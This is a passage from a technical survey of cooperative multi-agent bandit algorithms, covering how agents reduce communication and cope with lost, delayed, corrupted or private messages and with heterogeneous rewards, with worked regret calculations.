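Another way to save messages is to let one agent explore for everyone. In DPE2, the leader-based algorithm from the previous section, followers never report their rewards. According to *Adversarial Attacks on Cooperative Multi-agent Bandits* (2023), the followers play the arm the leader considers best, while the leader explores only arms whose upper confidence bounds exceed that arm's average reward. *An Optimal Algorithm for Multiplayer Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes the version for agents that must play different arms, in which the leader sends a message only when its set of best arms changes. These changes become rare as its estimates settle.

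*Multi-Player Approaches for Dueling Bandits* (2024) uses the same design for problems where agents see only which of two arms won a comparison. Its proof divides the group regret into the regret from electing a leader, the leader's own regret, and the followers' losses from wrong recommendations and from late ones. In the running example, the leader's regret of about 58 is below the central learner's 81 only because it leaves out the losses of the 99 followers. Those losses do not grow with T, but at this horizon they can be much larger than the leader's regret. Barnea and colleagues note that DPE2's additive term grows with the diameter.

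Agents can also share the work of exploring while sending few messages. In ComEx-UCB, from *When to Call Your Neighbor?* (2021), agents do not share rewards from the arm they currently believe is best. They play that arm in all but a logarithmic number of rounds, so the number of messages grows only like ln T.

Agents can send even fewer messages by reporting totals instead of single results. An inferior arm receives on the order of ln T/Δ² plays, so if agents report on it each time its number of plays doubles, it needs about log₂(ln T/Δ²) reports. For the 806 plays in the running example, that is about ten reports. The number of messages also grows double-logarithmically with T in UCB-TCOM, the algorithm of Wang, Yang and colleagues in which all agents act on common data. Barnea and colleagues put it at no more than the order of D·ln(ln T/Δ) messages per agent, with individual regret of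 order L/N + KD, where L is again Σₖ ln T/Δₖ.

On fully connected networks, the number of messages need not grow with T. *Cooperative Multi-agent Bandits* gives an algorithm, DoE-bandit, in which all agents play the arms in the same order, so each can compute the network's play count by multiplying its own by N. The confidence intervals are wider by a constant factor, but the regret keeps the optimal order. Each agent sends on the order of ln(1/Δ) messages, which is again of order ln T if the gaps shrink like a power of 1/T, as they do in the worst case.

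### Recommending arms without evidence

The shortest useful message is the number of an arm. In *The Gossiping Insert-Eliminate Algorithm for Multi-Agent Bandits* (2020), each agent runs UCB on a small set of arms and asks another agent for a recommendation at the end of each phase. If the recommended arm is not in its set, the agent adds it and drops the less played of two replaceable arms. The other arms in the set are permanent. A preset communication budget determines how often agents may ask. Good arms spread through the network because agents play them most.

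Barnea and colleagues give the individual regret as of order

Σ ln T/Δₖ, summed over the K/N + 2 arms with the smallest gaps (K/N rounded up).

Each agent therefore has to rule out only a few arms, but it does so without help. With 100 agents, 100 arms, equal gaps and 100,000 rounds, the leading term is about twice the central learner's if each agent explores three arms. With ten arms, it is about 24 times the central learner's, because each agent still explores three. With two arms, agents do no better than they would alone. The factor c thus grows with the number of agents once there are more agents than arms.

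LCC-UCB, the algorithm of *Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits with Limited Communication* (2021), also has agents recommend arms to each other. Each agent exchanges on the order of N·ln K·ln T bits over the whole game. According to Barnea and colleagues, its regret is of order √((K/N + δ)·D³·T), where δ is the largest number of neighbours. For the cycle of 100 agents in the running example, this is about 159,000 ignoring constants, which is more than the number of rounds. Even on better networks, this expression never falls below √T, however many agents take part.

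In *Coordinated versus decentralized exploration in multi-agent multi-armed bandits* (Chakraborty, Chua and colleagues, 2017), an agent must give up a play to broadcast its last reward, so communication adds directly to regret. If the better arm in the running example had an average reward of 0.5, broadcasting 806 results would lose about 400 in reward, or five times the central learner's regret. Agents in this model should therefore broadcast only when a result is likely to change what others do, so they first estimate the value of the information. In the paper's experiments, the agents soon did as well as a central planner.

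### Small messages on a timetable

None of these methods gives every agent a regret bound close to L/N for all network shapes. Barnea and colleagues obtain such bounds with two restricted versions of Coop-SE, one with short messages and one with few exchanges.

Coop-SE-CONGEST limits each message to the order of ln(NK) bits. To keep messages this short, agents send the total reward and play count for each arm instead of individual records. They send these totals only along the links of a spanning tree, a set of links that connects all agents without forming a cycle, so each result has exactly one route to each agent. In a network with cycles, the same result could reach an agent by two routes, and the agent could not recognize the duplicate once it was part of a total.

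Removing links can make the routes between agents much longer. If a cycle of 100 agents loses one link, the two agents it connected are then 99 links apart. This would weaken the regret guarantee of most algorithms, but the Coop-SE bound does not depend on the shape of the network.

A message with totals for all K arms is still too long, so agents report on one arm at a time. If they did this in an uncoordinated way, a report might wait up to K rounds at every agent along its route. A timetable prevents this. One agent is the root of the tree, and an agent at distance d from the root sends, in round t,

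- to its parent, news about arm t + d (modulo K);
- to its children, news about arm t − d (modulo K).

Suppose there are five arms. In round 10, an agent at distance 3 from the root sends its parent a report on arm 3, because 10 + 3 = 13 and 13 modulo 5 is 3. In round 11, the parent, at distance 2, is also due to report on arm 3, because 11 + 2 = 13. It therefore passes the report on at once, as does each later agent on the path to the root. On the way down, the distance d increases with the round t, so t − d stays the same and the report again never waits.

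A report can be delayed only at the start, while it waits for its turn, and when it switches from moving up the tree to moving down. Each delay lasts at most K rounds, so the result arrives at most 2K rounds later than if it were forwarded directly along the tree.

In the proof for Coop-SE, where a stage ends whenever the agent drops an arm, an extra delay of 2K rounds makes little difference to stages longer than 32K rounds. The shorter stages total at most on the order of K² rounds, and the Coop-SE bound already contains a K² term. The individual regret is therefore still of order

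L/N + K² + K√(ln T),

although the constant of the leading term is about four times as large. For 1,000 agents and five arms, each message has a few dozen bits, where Coop-SE sends about 1,000 records. (This assumes rewards of 0 or 1, whose totals are whole numbers. With other rewards the agents have to round.)

### Growing clusters

In Coop-SE-CONGEST, agents still send messages in every round. In Coop-SE-Comm-Cost, the messages are longer, with totals for all arms, but agents send them only a logarithmic number of times. The agents again use a spanning tree, and in phase i they divide it into connected clusters of at least 2ⁱ agents each, or a single cluster if the network is smaller than that. They form the clusters by cutting the tree at distances from the root that are multiples of 2ⁱ. If a branch below a cut has too few agents, it stays attached to the cluster above. Every agent is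 then within 2ⁱ⁺¹ links of the head of its cluster.

Each phase has three parts of 2ⁱ⁺¹ rounds:

1. The agents at the edge of the cluster send their totals inward. Every agent on the way adds its own, and the head receives the sum.
2. The head drops the arms that are clearly inferior and sends the list of survivors outward.
3. All agents in the cluster play the surviving arms in turn, in silence.

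The agents keep playing during the first two parts as well. Each agent sends messages in at most two rounds per phase, and there are log₂(T/6) phases, rounded up. For T = 100,000 rounds, there are 15 phases, so each agent sends messages in at most 30 rounds.

In phase i, a cluster of at least 2ⁱ agents plays for at least 2ⁱ⁺¹ rounds, which gives on the order of 4ⁱ results. This matches the rate on a line where agents forward everything, since each agent there receives about τ² records in τ rounds. On a path of 100 agents, the cluster includes the whole network by phase 7, which begins after 762 rounds. An arm that is easy to rule out is gone by then, because small clusters are enough to rule it out.

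Since a head can use only results from earlier phases, many arms may disappear at once. The few that remain then get far more plays in the new phase than the evidence against them would justify. Barnea and colleagues show that the cost of such a phase is at most a constant times the cost of an earlier phase in which the number of arms did not fall so sharply. Up to log₂ K sharp falls can follow one another, and this adds a factor of ln K to the bound on individual regret:

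L·ln K/N + K·ln K·ln T.

The paper's abstract omits the ln K factors. For a fixed number of arms, the leading term is within a constant factor of the central learner's share, but the constants in the proof are in the thousands.

It is an open question whether agents can use both short messages and few exchanges on any network while keeping the same individual guarantee. DEMAB comes close to both, but it relies on a server that all agents can reach at once, and it bounds only the group regret.

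### What each saving requires

The table leaves out constants. DDUCB, the gossip algorithm with stages, is there for comparison, and ρ is its spectral gap.

| Algorithm | Regret per agent | Bound holds for | Communication | Global structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination with exchanges | λ·Σₖ ln(NT)/(NΔₖ) | average | at most log(NT)/log λ exchanges | all agents exchange at once |
| DEMAB | √(KT ln T/N) | average | ln(NK) numbers per agent | server |
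| DEMAB without solitary start | L/N | average | ln T numbers per agent | server |
| DPE2 | L for the leader, no growth with T for followers | group | when the leader's favorite changes | leader |
| UCB-TCOM | L/N + KD | every agent | D·ln(ln T/Δ) messages per agent | known diameter |
| Gossiping Insert-Eliminate | ln T/Δₖ summed over K/N + 2 arms | every agent | one arm number per phase | none |
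| Coop-SE-CONGEST | L/N + K² + K√(ln T) | every agent | ln(NK) bits per message, every round | spanning tree |
| Coop-SE-Comm-Cost | L·ln K/N + K·ln K·ln T | every agent | ln T sending rounds, totals for K arms | spanning tree |
| DDUCB | L/N + K·ln N/√ρ | average | 2K numbers per message, every round | bound on ρ |

Most of the reduction in communication depends on structure that the agents must set up together beforehand. A server or leader needs a route to every agent, and on a sparse network each exchange with it takes up to 2D rounds. With a spanning tree, every agent must know its parent and its distance from the root. Standard distributed algorithms can build the tree using an amount of communication that does not grow with T, but the tree has no spare route if a link fails.

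A gossip agent communicates only with its neighbours and has no special role, but it sends far more. In the running example, a DDUCB agent sends four numbers to each neighbour in each of 100,000 rounds. The recommendation algorithm needs neither structure nor long messages, but the leading term of its regret can be many times the central learner's.

### When arms share a parameter

In a stochastic linear bandit, each arm is a known vector x with d coordinates, and its average reward is the inner product of x and an unknown vector θ. Every observed reward gives information about θ, so the agents need only a shared estimate of θ, not separate totals for each arm. A central learner that makes all NT plays has minimax regret of order d√(NT), up to logarithmic factors.

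For a fixed set of arms, Wang, Hu and colleagues propose the algorithm DELB. At the start of each phase, the server and all agents solve the same G-optimal design problem, which selects at most 48·d·ln ln d arms whose results together determine all average rewards equally well. The server divides the plays of these arms among the agents, collects the averages, estimates θ by linear regression and sends the estimate to all agents. Each agent then drops every arm whose estimated reward is more than 2^(1−l) below the best, where l is the phase number. Nobody has to send a list of surviving arms, since each agent can compute it from the estimate.

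The group regret is of order d√(NT ln T), and the agents send on the order of (Nd + d ln ln d)·ln T numbers, regardless of the number of arms. With N = 100 agents, d = 10 dimensions and T = 100,000 rounds, that is about 12,000 numbers, ignoring constants, compared with ten billion if agents shared every result immediately. A gossip algorithm by Korda and colleagues has nearly the same regret, but its communication grows in proportion to T.

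DELB fails if the available arms change from round to round, as when the options depend on the current customer, because the server cannot assign plays of arms that may not be available. The same paper's DisLinUCB handles this case. Its agents follow a UCB rule and send on the order of N^1.5·d³ numbers, which is a million in the example. The regret is of order d√(NT)·ln²T, so the additional communication makes up for the lack of a common plan and preserves the leading order up to logarithms.

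DisLinUCB requires all agents to synchronize at the same time. He, Wang, Min and Gu removed this requirement in 2022 with FedLinUCB, in which an agent can contact the server without involving the others. The regret stays near-optimal, but the number of contacts is of order d·N², up to logarithmic factors, compared with d·N^1.5 for DisLinUCB.

An ordinary bandit with d arms is a linear bandit whose arms point along the d axes, so the lower bound for DEMAB suggests that agents in the linear case need to send at least on the order of N numbers when N is much larger than d. In 2023, Amani, Lattimore and colleagues proved a stronger bound for arms that vary at random, showing that any algorithm with optimal regret must communicate at least on the order of dN. They also gave such an algorithm that matches this bound up to logarithmic factors.

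## What if messages travel only one step, get lost or are false?

In the previous sections, some methods kept the leading term of the regret close to the central learner's because results, or conclusions drawn from them, eventually reached the whole network. If agents hear only from their direct neighbours and forward nothing, each agent has a fixed number of sources however long the game lasts. Having fewer sources multiplies the part of the regret that grows with T, and so does losing messages. False messages can make regret grow in proportion to T.

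### Groups in which everyone hears everyone

When messages travel only one step, the simplest rule is for each agent to run UCB on its own results and those of its direct neighbours. Kolla, Jagannathan and Gopalan (2016), in *Collaborative Learning of Stochastic Bandits over a Social Network*, bounded this rule's regret for several networks. The bound is easiest to understand for a clique, a group of agents who are all linked to one another and so see every play in the group. Once the members together have played an inferior arm often enough to rule it out, they all stop playing it, apart from rare exceptions. A clique of any size therefore has about the same total regret as one isolated agent, ignoring terms that do not grow with T.

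The clique cover number is the smallest number of cliques into which one can divide the network, and it multiplies the leading term. A complete network is a single clique, so its factor is 1. On a cycle of 100 agents no three agents are all linked, so the largest cliques are pairs, and it takes 50 of them to cover the cycle. The leading term of the bound is then 50 times that of a single learner, compared with 100 times for isolated agents. (These factors compare terms in ln T. The earlier figure of 71 for isolation was lower because it allowed for the central learner's longer horizon.)

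The running example has two arms, a gap of 0.1 and 100,000 rounds. With an optimal rule, 50 pairs of agents would lose about 2,880 to leading order, compared with 5,760 for isolated agents and 81 for the central learner. The constants in the proof by Kolla and colleagues are 16 times larger.

Adding links does not always improve this bound. Each agent has more neighbours on the wrapped 10 by 10 grid than on the cycle, but the grid also has no triangles, so its clique cover number is also 50.

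Dubey and Pentland (2020), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Bandits with Heavy Tails*, obtained the same factor for rewards with occasional extreme values. A plain average is unreliable for such rewards, so their agents use a trimmed mean, which leaves out results beyond a threshold. The trimmed mean requires individual records, which gossip does not provide. *When to Call Your Neighbor?* proves the same factor when agents report only the results of arms they do not currently believe to be the best.

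If agents forward each record over γ links, any γ + 1 consecutive agents on the cycle count as a clique. The factor falls to 20 when γ = 4 and to 10 when γ = 9. The factor is 1 once γ reaches the diameter, which *QuACK* (2024) also notes in its summary of Dubey and Pentland's result.

### How much of the loss is unavoidable?

For isolated agents, the factor of 100 matches the Lai–Robbins lower bound. The factor of 50 for the cycle is only an upper bound.

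Kolla and colleagues prove a lower bound of N/3 for the cycle, or about 33 for 100 agents, but only for rules that are "non-altruistic" and "individually consistent". A non-altruistic agent almost stops playing an inferior arm once it has enough results from it, even if more would help its neighbours. An individually consistent agent keeps its regret low whatever happens outside its neighbourhood, so it cannot rely on a neighbour's choices alone. UCB and Thompson sampling have both properties.

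Such an agent must see about 576 results from the worse arm in the running example, counting its own and its two neighbours'. Three agents see each play, so the cycle needs at least 100 × 576/3, or 19,200 plays. The total is this low only if all agents explore at the same pace. If every second agent does all the exploring, the agents in between soon have enough results from their two neighbours and never play the arm themselves. Each of the 50 explorers then sees only its own results and must play the arm 576 times, which makes 28,800 plays in total and gives the factor of 50.

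Uneven exploring can greatly increase regret in a star network, where each outer agent's only neighbour is the hub. The hub sees everyone's results and rules out the worse arm within a few rounds. After that, it sends the outer agents results only from the better arm, so each of them must rule out the worse arm alone. Kolla and colleagues simulated this over 100,000 rounds with average rewards of 0.7 and 0.5. In a star of five agents, the hub played the worse arm 66 times and each outer agent played it 448 times. In a star of 100, the hub played it once and each outer agent 514 times. They also prove that the factor is at least N − 1 for self-reliant rules of this kind if the star is large enough compared with ln T. In the simulated problem, this requires at least about 264 agents.

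### Copying a better-placed neighbour

Agents can avoid this problem by giving up some independence. In Follow Your Leader, also by Kolla and colleagues, the leaders form a dominating set, so every other agent has at least one leader as a neighbour. Each leader runs UCB on its own results and those of its followers, and each follower plays whatever its leader played in the previous round. A leader and its followers therefore act like one learner with several plays per round, and the leading term of the regret is proportional to the number of leaders.

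A star needs one leader, the hub, which reduces the factor from 99 to 1. On a cycle of 100 agents, each leader can serve itself and two neighbours, so 34 leaders are enough. The wrapped grid needs 20.

| Network of 100 agents | UCB on neighbours' results, upper bound | Lower bound for self-reliant rules | Follow Your Leader, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cycle | 50 | 33 | 34 |
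| Star | 99 | 1 (N − 1 for very large stars) | 1 |
| No links | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Finding the smallest dominating set is computationally hard in general, though fast approximations exist. Followers also depend on their leader and copy its mistakes if it runs a bad rule, so the lower bound for self-reliant rules does not apply to them.

For any rule on a connected network, the known lower bound has a factor of only 1. Dubey and Pentland expect tighter bounds to be possible for agents whose messages do not cross the whole network. Kolla and colleagues leave open how low regret can go with one-step sharing. One difficulty is that agents see which arms their neighbours play as well as the rewards they get, so an agent could pass on a conclusion through its choice of arms even though it forwards no records.

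The network does enter two lower bounds on minimax regret by Madhushani, Dubey and colleagues (2021), in *One More Step Towards Reality*. For any rule, the group regret is at least of order

√(KN(T + d̃)),

where d̃ is the sum of the distances from an agent to all others, averaged over the agents. On the cycle d̃ is 2,500, which raises the bound for 100,000 rounds by about one percent. The other bound is for agents that treat messages purely as extra data and do not coordinate their strategies. It is of order √(KNT·N/(1 + δ̄)), where δ̄ is the average number of agents within range of an agent's messages. With one-step sharing on the cycle, this is 5.8 times the centralized benchmark, ignoring constants, while isolation costs a factor of 10.

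### Messages that fail to arrive

Now suppose that each link works with probability p in each round and that agents never resend lost messages. Madhushani and Leonard (2020), in *Distributed Bandits*, studied networks in which every agent has the same number δ of neighbours and derived a factor of N/(1 + pδ). For the cycle of 100 agents, this is 33 with perfect links and 50 when half the messages fail. But their proof treats a limit on a random count of results as a limit on its average, which works only if neighbours gather evidence at the same pace. If every second agent does all the exploring, the factor is 50 even with perfect links. In their simulations with 20 agents, regret did follow the general pattern, falling as links became more reliable and falling faster when agents had more neighbours.

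The bound by Madhushani and colleagues covers any network. If agents use every message they receive, the factor is

(1 − p)·N + p·χ,

where χ is the clique cover number. It moves in a straight line from isolation to perfect one-step sharing. On the cycle it is 55 when a tenth of the messages fail and 75 when half of them do.

Forwarding helps less on unreliable links because a record must survive every step. If each link on the cycle works 90 percent of the time, the formula gives a factor of about 43 for forwarding over three links but about 58 for nine, which is worse than not forwarding. These losses multiply the leading term because a lost record is never recovered. If agents repeated each record until the neighbour confirmed it, a failure would only cause a delay.

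Delay by itself is much cheaper. For one-step messages that arrive after a random but bounded time with mean τ, the same paper proves that the additional regret is at most

(Nτ + 2 ln T + 2√(Nτ ln T)) · Σₖ Δₖ

with high probability. In the running example, a mean delay of ten rounds adds about 124. This is the same kind of additive term that Joulani and colleagues found for a single learner.

On irregular networks, more reliable links can increase regret. Well-connected agents learn sooner and stop exploring, which leaves their neighbours with less evidence about the inferior arms, as in the star. Madhushani and colleagues' algorithm RCL-LF therefore has agents discard some messages on purpose. An agent keeps each message with a probability equal to the smallest number of neighbours any agent has, divided by its own number of neighbours. The hub of a 100-agent star would use only one message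 in 99. All agents then keep the same amount of data on average, and their knowledge stays more similar.

The theorem for RCL-LF doesn't explain why discarding messages should help, since doing so can only increase its bound or leave it unchanged. The evidence comes from simulations with 50 agents, ten arms and 500 rounds. Discarding reduced regret on random trees and on networks made of several stars, but made little difference on networks where agents had similar numbers of neighbours. In another simulation, with perfect links, agents also did better when they waited two rounds before using messages, which, like discarding, made their data more alike.

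### Rewards altered on the way

Messages can also be false. Madhushani and colleagues let an adversary change every transmitted reward by up to an amount b that the agents do not know. The adversary may take earlier choices and rewards into account.

Their algorithm, RCL-RC, again restricts exploration to the agents in a dominating set, and the rest imitate them. In each epoch, an exploring agent picks arms at random, with lower probability for arms with larger estimated gaps. After each epoch, it runs UCB on its own results alone while it waits for its imitators' results.

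The regret bound has a logarithmic term proportional to the number of exploring agents and a term of order K·N·T·γ·b, where γ is the range of the messages and b is the size of the alteration. In the running example with one-step messages, an alteration of only 0.001 makes the second term about 20,000, ignoring constants, which is more than three times the regret of isolated agents.

Madhushani and colleagues conjecture that this linear growth with T is unavoidable, because other researchers have proved a similar lower bound for a single learner with corrupted observations. But in Madhushani and colleagues' model, each agent sees its own rewards correctly and only transmitted rewards are altered. Agents that ignored all messages would therefore have regret of order N·ln T, so the conjecture can hold only for agents that have to rely on what others send. In the simulations, with alterations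 of up to 0.01 over 500 rounds, RCL-RC had lower regret than both isolated UCB and cooperative UCB without protection.

### Private rewards and lying agents

Agents may also want to withhold data. A hospital, for example, might want to share which treatment works without revealing any patient's outcome. Dubey and Pentland (2020), in *Private and Byzantine-Proof Cooperative Decision-Making*, use differential privacy, under which changing a single reward may change the probability of any message by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Each agent sends its play count and average reward for every arm. It adds random noise to the averages first and updates them only at increasing intervals. Because the sender adds the noise, a curious neighbour never sees the exact averages.

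In their bound the network still multiplies the leading term by the clique cover number, but privacy adds only

N·(1/ε + 2.6)·Σₖ Δₖ.

With ε = 0.1, this is 126 in the running example, and it does not depend on T or the shape of the network.

The same paper deals with Byzantine agents, which may send false information. With probability q, such an agent replaces a reward in its message with a draw from some other fixed distribution. The receivers know q, or an upper limit on it, but not which messages are false. They use another version of the trimmed mean. They use half of the rewards to find a range in which most rewards lie, and their estimate is the average of the rewards in the other half that fall within this range.

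More data reduce the random error of this estimate, but an error of up to σ√q remains. This can reduce the apparent gap between two arms from Δ to Δ − 2σ√q, so the agents need more plays to tell them apart. In the running example σ is 0.5, so the apparent gap is 0.1 − √q. The agents need about 2.1 times as many plays if one message in 1,000 is false, and four times as many if one in 400 is false. At one in 100 the apparent gap is zero, and the guarantee fails. (The theorem's printed condition lacks the square root and would wrongly allow higher values of q.) Dubey and Pentland tested the method with 200 agents and one false message in 1,000, and its regret was much lower than that of isolated UCB.

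The two protections are hard to combine because privacy works best with noisy averages, which hide individual rewards, while the trimmed mean needs individual rewards to find suspicious ones. Dubey and Pentland leave open whether agents can have both protections.

### Does copying a false result make it worse?

Shi (2026), in *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits*, reaches a different conclusion about summaries and individual results. Here the adversary alters what the agents themselves observe, so ignoring messages is no protection. The alterations over the whole game add up to at most Γ. (The paper allows several objectives, which a fixed function combines into one score, but a single reward is enough to see the point.)

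Shi's bound on group regret is of order √(KNT) + Γ′, up to logarithmic factors. The effective corruption Γ′ counts each alteration once for every separate estimate that includes it. If agents broadcast every result and each agent adds it to its own data, Γ′ is NΓ. If they broadcast totals and all use the same network-wide sum, or if they share only recommendations, Γ′ is just Γ.

Suppose ten agents have played an arm 100 times in total, and the adversary has lowered one of the results by 1. If the agents share totals, the network-wide average is too low by 0.01. Shi's rule adds Γ′/100 = 0.01 to the UCB bonus to make up for this. If they share individual results, all ten agents hold a copy of the false one, so Γ′ is 10 and the rule adds 0.1. The agents then need 1,000 results instead of 100 before this part of the bonus falls to 0.01. In general, they keep playing an inferior arm until it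 has about Γ′/Δ results. Each of these plays adds Δ to the regret, so the total increase is about Γ′.

But in the example, each agent's average is too low by exactly 0.01 in both cases. Agents that have all the individual results can add them up to get the same totals, so a bonus based on Γ would protect them equally well. The N-fold penalty therefore comes from a rule that counts copies as additional damage, not from the shared data.

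Shi states a matching lower bound of order NΓ for sharing individual results. But the adversary in the proof may alter results by up to NΓ/8, which exceeds the budget of Γ when there are more than eight agents. If the adversary stays within the budget, the same argument gives a bound of only order Γ.

In Shi's simulations, with 5 to 20 agents and 20 arms, regret rose with Γ about N times as fast when agents shared individual results as when they shared totals. The wider bonuses would produce this difference. Agents that shared only recommendations also avoided the steeper rise, but they had higher regret when there was little corruption because they coordinated less well.

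### When agents have to check

If Γ is fixed, corruption adds a fixed amount to the regret, up to a logarithmic factor. If Γ grows in proportion to the number of plays, the regret can too. An adversary can make the two arms look the same by lowering each of the better arm's rewards by Δ on average. In the running example, agents that cannot tell the arms apart play each about five million times, so the adversary needs a budget Γ of about 500,000, or 0.05 per play averaged over both arms. The agents then lose about 500,000, as if they chose at random, and more corrupted data does not help them.

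The agents need some results that the adversary cannot corrupt. Shi allows the team a limited number of verified plays, in which an agent decides to have the reward checked before seeing it and then observes the true value. Agents attach a certificate to their recommendations, a confidence interval computed only from verified results. As soon as one arm's interval lies above all the others, every agent switches to that arm for the rest of the game.

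The number of checks this takes is of order

K·ln(KNT)/Δ²,

and it does not depend on Γ. With the interval widths in Shi's proof and a failure probability of one percent, the running example requires about 17,700 checks per arm, or 35,400 in total. This is about 0.35 percent of the ten million plays. A hundred agents that checked every result from the start would be finished after 354 rounds. By then they would have lost about 1,770, which is 22 times the central learner's regret without corruption but less than a third of what isolated agents would lose without it. In Shi's simulations of heavy corruption, regret fell sharply once the number of checks passed this threshold, while agents that shared recommendations without certificates continued to follow misleading advice.

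## What if the same arm pays different agents differently?

Until now, each arm has had the same average reward for every agent. When an arm's average differs between agents, the rewards are called heterogeneous. *Distributed Multi-Armed Bandits* (Zhu and Liu, 2021) gives the example of countries testing treatments during a pandemic. Training, protocols and equipment differ, so each country's results have a regional bias, and the treatment that looks best in one country may not be the best overall. The agents usually still share the goal of playing the arm with the best average over all of them.

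If μᵢₖ is the average reward of arm k for agent i, the common average of the arm is

μₖ = (1/N) · Σᵢ μᵢₖ,

and the gap Δₖ is the difference between the highest common average and μₖ. Every play of arm k adds Δₖ to the regret, whichever agent makes it and whatever reward that agent receives.

### Why an agent cannot learn alone

Suppose two agents have the following average rewards.

| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
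|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Agent B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Common average | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Arm 1 is the best overall, but agent A's own data favor arm 2 and agent B's favor arm 3. If each runs UCB alone, it settles on its own favorite and loses 0.1 per round, or about 10,000 over 100,000 rounds. (The example needs three arms. With only two, if both agents preferred the same arm, that arm would also have the better common average.)

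A cleverer rule would not help. If arm 2 gave agent B 0.5 instead of 0.1, its common average would be 0.7 and it would be the best arm. Agent A's own rewards would not change, so without messages it would behave the same way in both cases. In the original case it loses 0.1 in every round it does not play arm 1, and in the altered case it loses at least 0.1 in every round it does not play arm 2. It cannot play both arms in the same round, so it loses at least 5,000 in at least one of the two cases.

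Isolated agents learn the best arm slowly when rewards are homogeneous, but when rewards are heterogeneous they may never learn which arm is best for the whole group, and their regret then grows in proportion to T. Several methods from the previous sections fail because they also judge arms by the rewards of only some agents. Agents that hear only from their neighbours find the best arm for their neighbourhood, and a leader that explores for everyone finds the best arm for itself. Coop-SE lets agents drop an arm based on the records of nearby agents, who may not represent the whole group.

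A central learner can avoid this difficulty by spreading its plays of an arm evenly over the agents. The average result of n such plays estimates the common average with variance σ²/n, just as with homogeneous rewards. The benchmark in the running example (100 agents, two arms, a gap of 0.1, noise variance 1/4 and 100,000 rounds) is therefore still about 81.

*Federated Multi-Armed Bandits* (Shi and Shen, 2021) obtains regret of the optimal order, independent of the number of agents, if a server reaches every agent and the agents report at well-chosen intervals. On a network, agents have to produce balanced averages without a server.

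### Averaging the averages

Dividing gossiped reward totals by gossiped play counts, as DDUCB does, gives more weight to agents that play the arm more often. If arm 2 has a mean reward of 0.9 for agent A and 0.1 for agent B, and A has played it 900 times and B 100 times, the pooled average is about 0.82 instead of 0.5.

Zhu and Liu's agents gossip about averages instead. In each round, an agent takes a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' estimates for an arm, then adds the change in its own average reward from that arm since the previous round:

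zᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·zⱼ(t) + [x̄ᵢ(t+1) − x̄ᵢ(t)].

Here zᵢ is agent i's estimate of the common average, x̄ᵢ is the average of its own rewards from the arm, and wᵢⱼ are the entries of the gossip matrix. Gossip preserves the network-wide sum, so the estimates always add up to the sum of the local averages, which weights every agent equally.

The agents must also explore at a similar pace. If 99 agents have played an arm 1,000 times each and one agent has played it once, they have made 99,001 plays in total, but the average of their averages is only as precise as it would be with about 9,100 plays spread evenly among them. Zhu and Liu therefore have agents pass the highest play count for each arm through the network. An agent that is K or more plays behind on any arm must play one of those arms next, and otherwise it follows a UCB rule. This keeps every agent fewer than K(K + 2N) plays behind on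 each arm, or 404 in the running example.

For each agent, the leading term of the regret bound is

Σₖ 12(1 + β)⁴ ln T/(dᵢΔₖ),

where dᵢ is the number of the agent's neighbours, counting itself, and β is any positive constant. On a complete network dᵢ = N, so the group regret has the same order as the central learner's. On a cycle dᵢ = 3, and the group's leading term is about N/3 times as large. Agents that know N can use it in place of dᵢ and achieve the central order on any connected network.

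The algorithm also works with one-way links and with networks that change over time, as long as information from any agent can reach all others within some fixed number of rounds. But the additive term in its bound is very large. Even on the complete network, the bound on each agent's plays of the worse arm is at least 202,000 in the running example, which is twice the number of rounds. The proof also has a gap, because it replaces a sum over all possible combinations of the agents' play counts with its largest term, which is not valid in general.

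### Links that work at random

Unlike forwarding without repeats, gossip loses no information when a link fails if both agents notice the failure. They keep their current numbers for that round, so the network-wide sum stays the same, but mixing takes longer.

*Decentralized Randomly Distributed Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit with Heterogeneous Rewards* (Xu and Klabjan, 2023) studies Erdős–Rényi networks, in which any two agents can communicate with probability p in each round. The analysis requires p to be high enough that the network is almost certainly connected in every round. For 16 agents and 10,000 rounds, p must be at least about 0.95.

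Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) removed this condition in *Distributed Multi-Agent Bandits Over Erdős-Rényi Random Networks*. They start from any connected base network, and in each round every link works with the same probability p > 0, independently of the others. The working links need not connect all the agents in any single round.

Their algorithm, Gossip Successive Elimination (GSE), has each agent do the following in every round:

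1. It plays the surviving arm that it has played least often.
2. It updates its estimates by the same formula as Zhu and Liu's agents, giving weight 1/N to each neighbour it can currently reach and the remaining weight to itself.
3. It drops an arm if the arm's confidence interval lies entirely below that of another arm.
4. It also drops every arm that a neighbour it can currently reach has dropped.

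Playing the arms in turn keeps the agents' play counts close together, so no agent dominates the estimates. The confidence interval extends on each side of the estimate by

√(4 ln T/(N·m)) + 4(√N + τ)/m,

where m is the number of times the agent has played the arm beyond an initial K·L plays. The first part covers noise in the rewards and the second covers incomplete mixing. The two constants, apart from rounding, are

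τ = 2N ln T/(pλ) and L = 2N ln(NT)/|ln(1 − p)|.

λ is the algebraic connectivity of the base network, the second-smallest eigenvalue of its Laplacian matrix. This matrix has each agent's number of links on the diagonal and −1 for every link. For 100 agents, λ is 100 on the complete graph, 0.098 on the square grid and 0.0039 on the cycle. The average gossip matrix has spectral gap pλ/N, so τ is roughly the number of rounds that gossip needs to make a disagreement negligible. L allows for long outages, since over a long game some link is likely to fail many times in a row.

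Liu and colleagues bound each agent's regret by

Σₖ [64 ln T/(NΔₖ) + 16(√N + τ)] + KL + 3KN·Δmax,

where the sum runs over the inferior arms and Δmax is the largest gap. For the whole group, this is of order

Σₖ ln T/Δₖ + KN² ln T/(pλ) + KN² ln(NT)/p.

(The printed theorem omits the K in the second term, although summing over the arms produces it. The term KL also seems too small when the gaps add up to more than 1, because agents play every arm about KL times before they can drop any.)

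On a complete base network, the factor N can be dropped from L. With half the links working in each round, the bound for an agent in the running example is then about 1,140, compared with a regret of 5,000 from choosing at random. The first term contributes only about 74 of the 1,140 and becomes the largest part only at gaps below about 0.007. On the grid and the cycle, the bound is useless at this horizon because it exceeds 10,000, the regret from playing the worse arm in every round.

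Part of the problem is that GSE gives each working link on the cycle a gossip weight of only 1/100. A weight of 1/4 would also keep the rows and columns summing to one, and gossip would mix 25 times faster.

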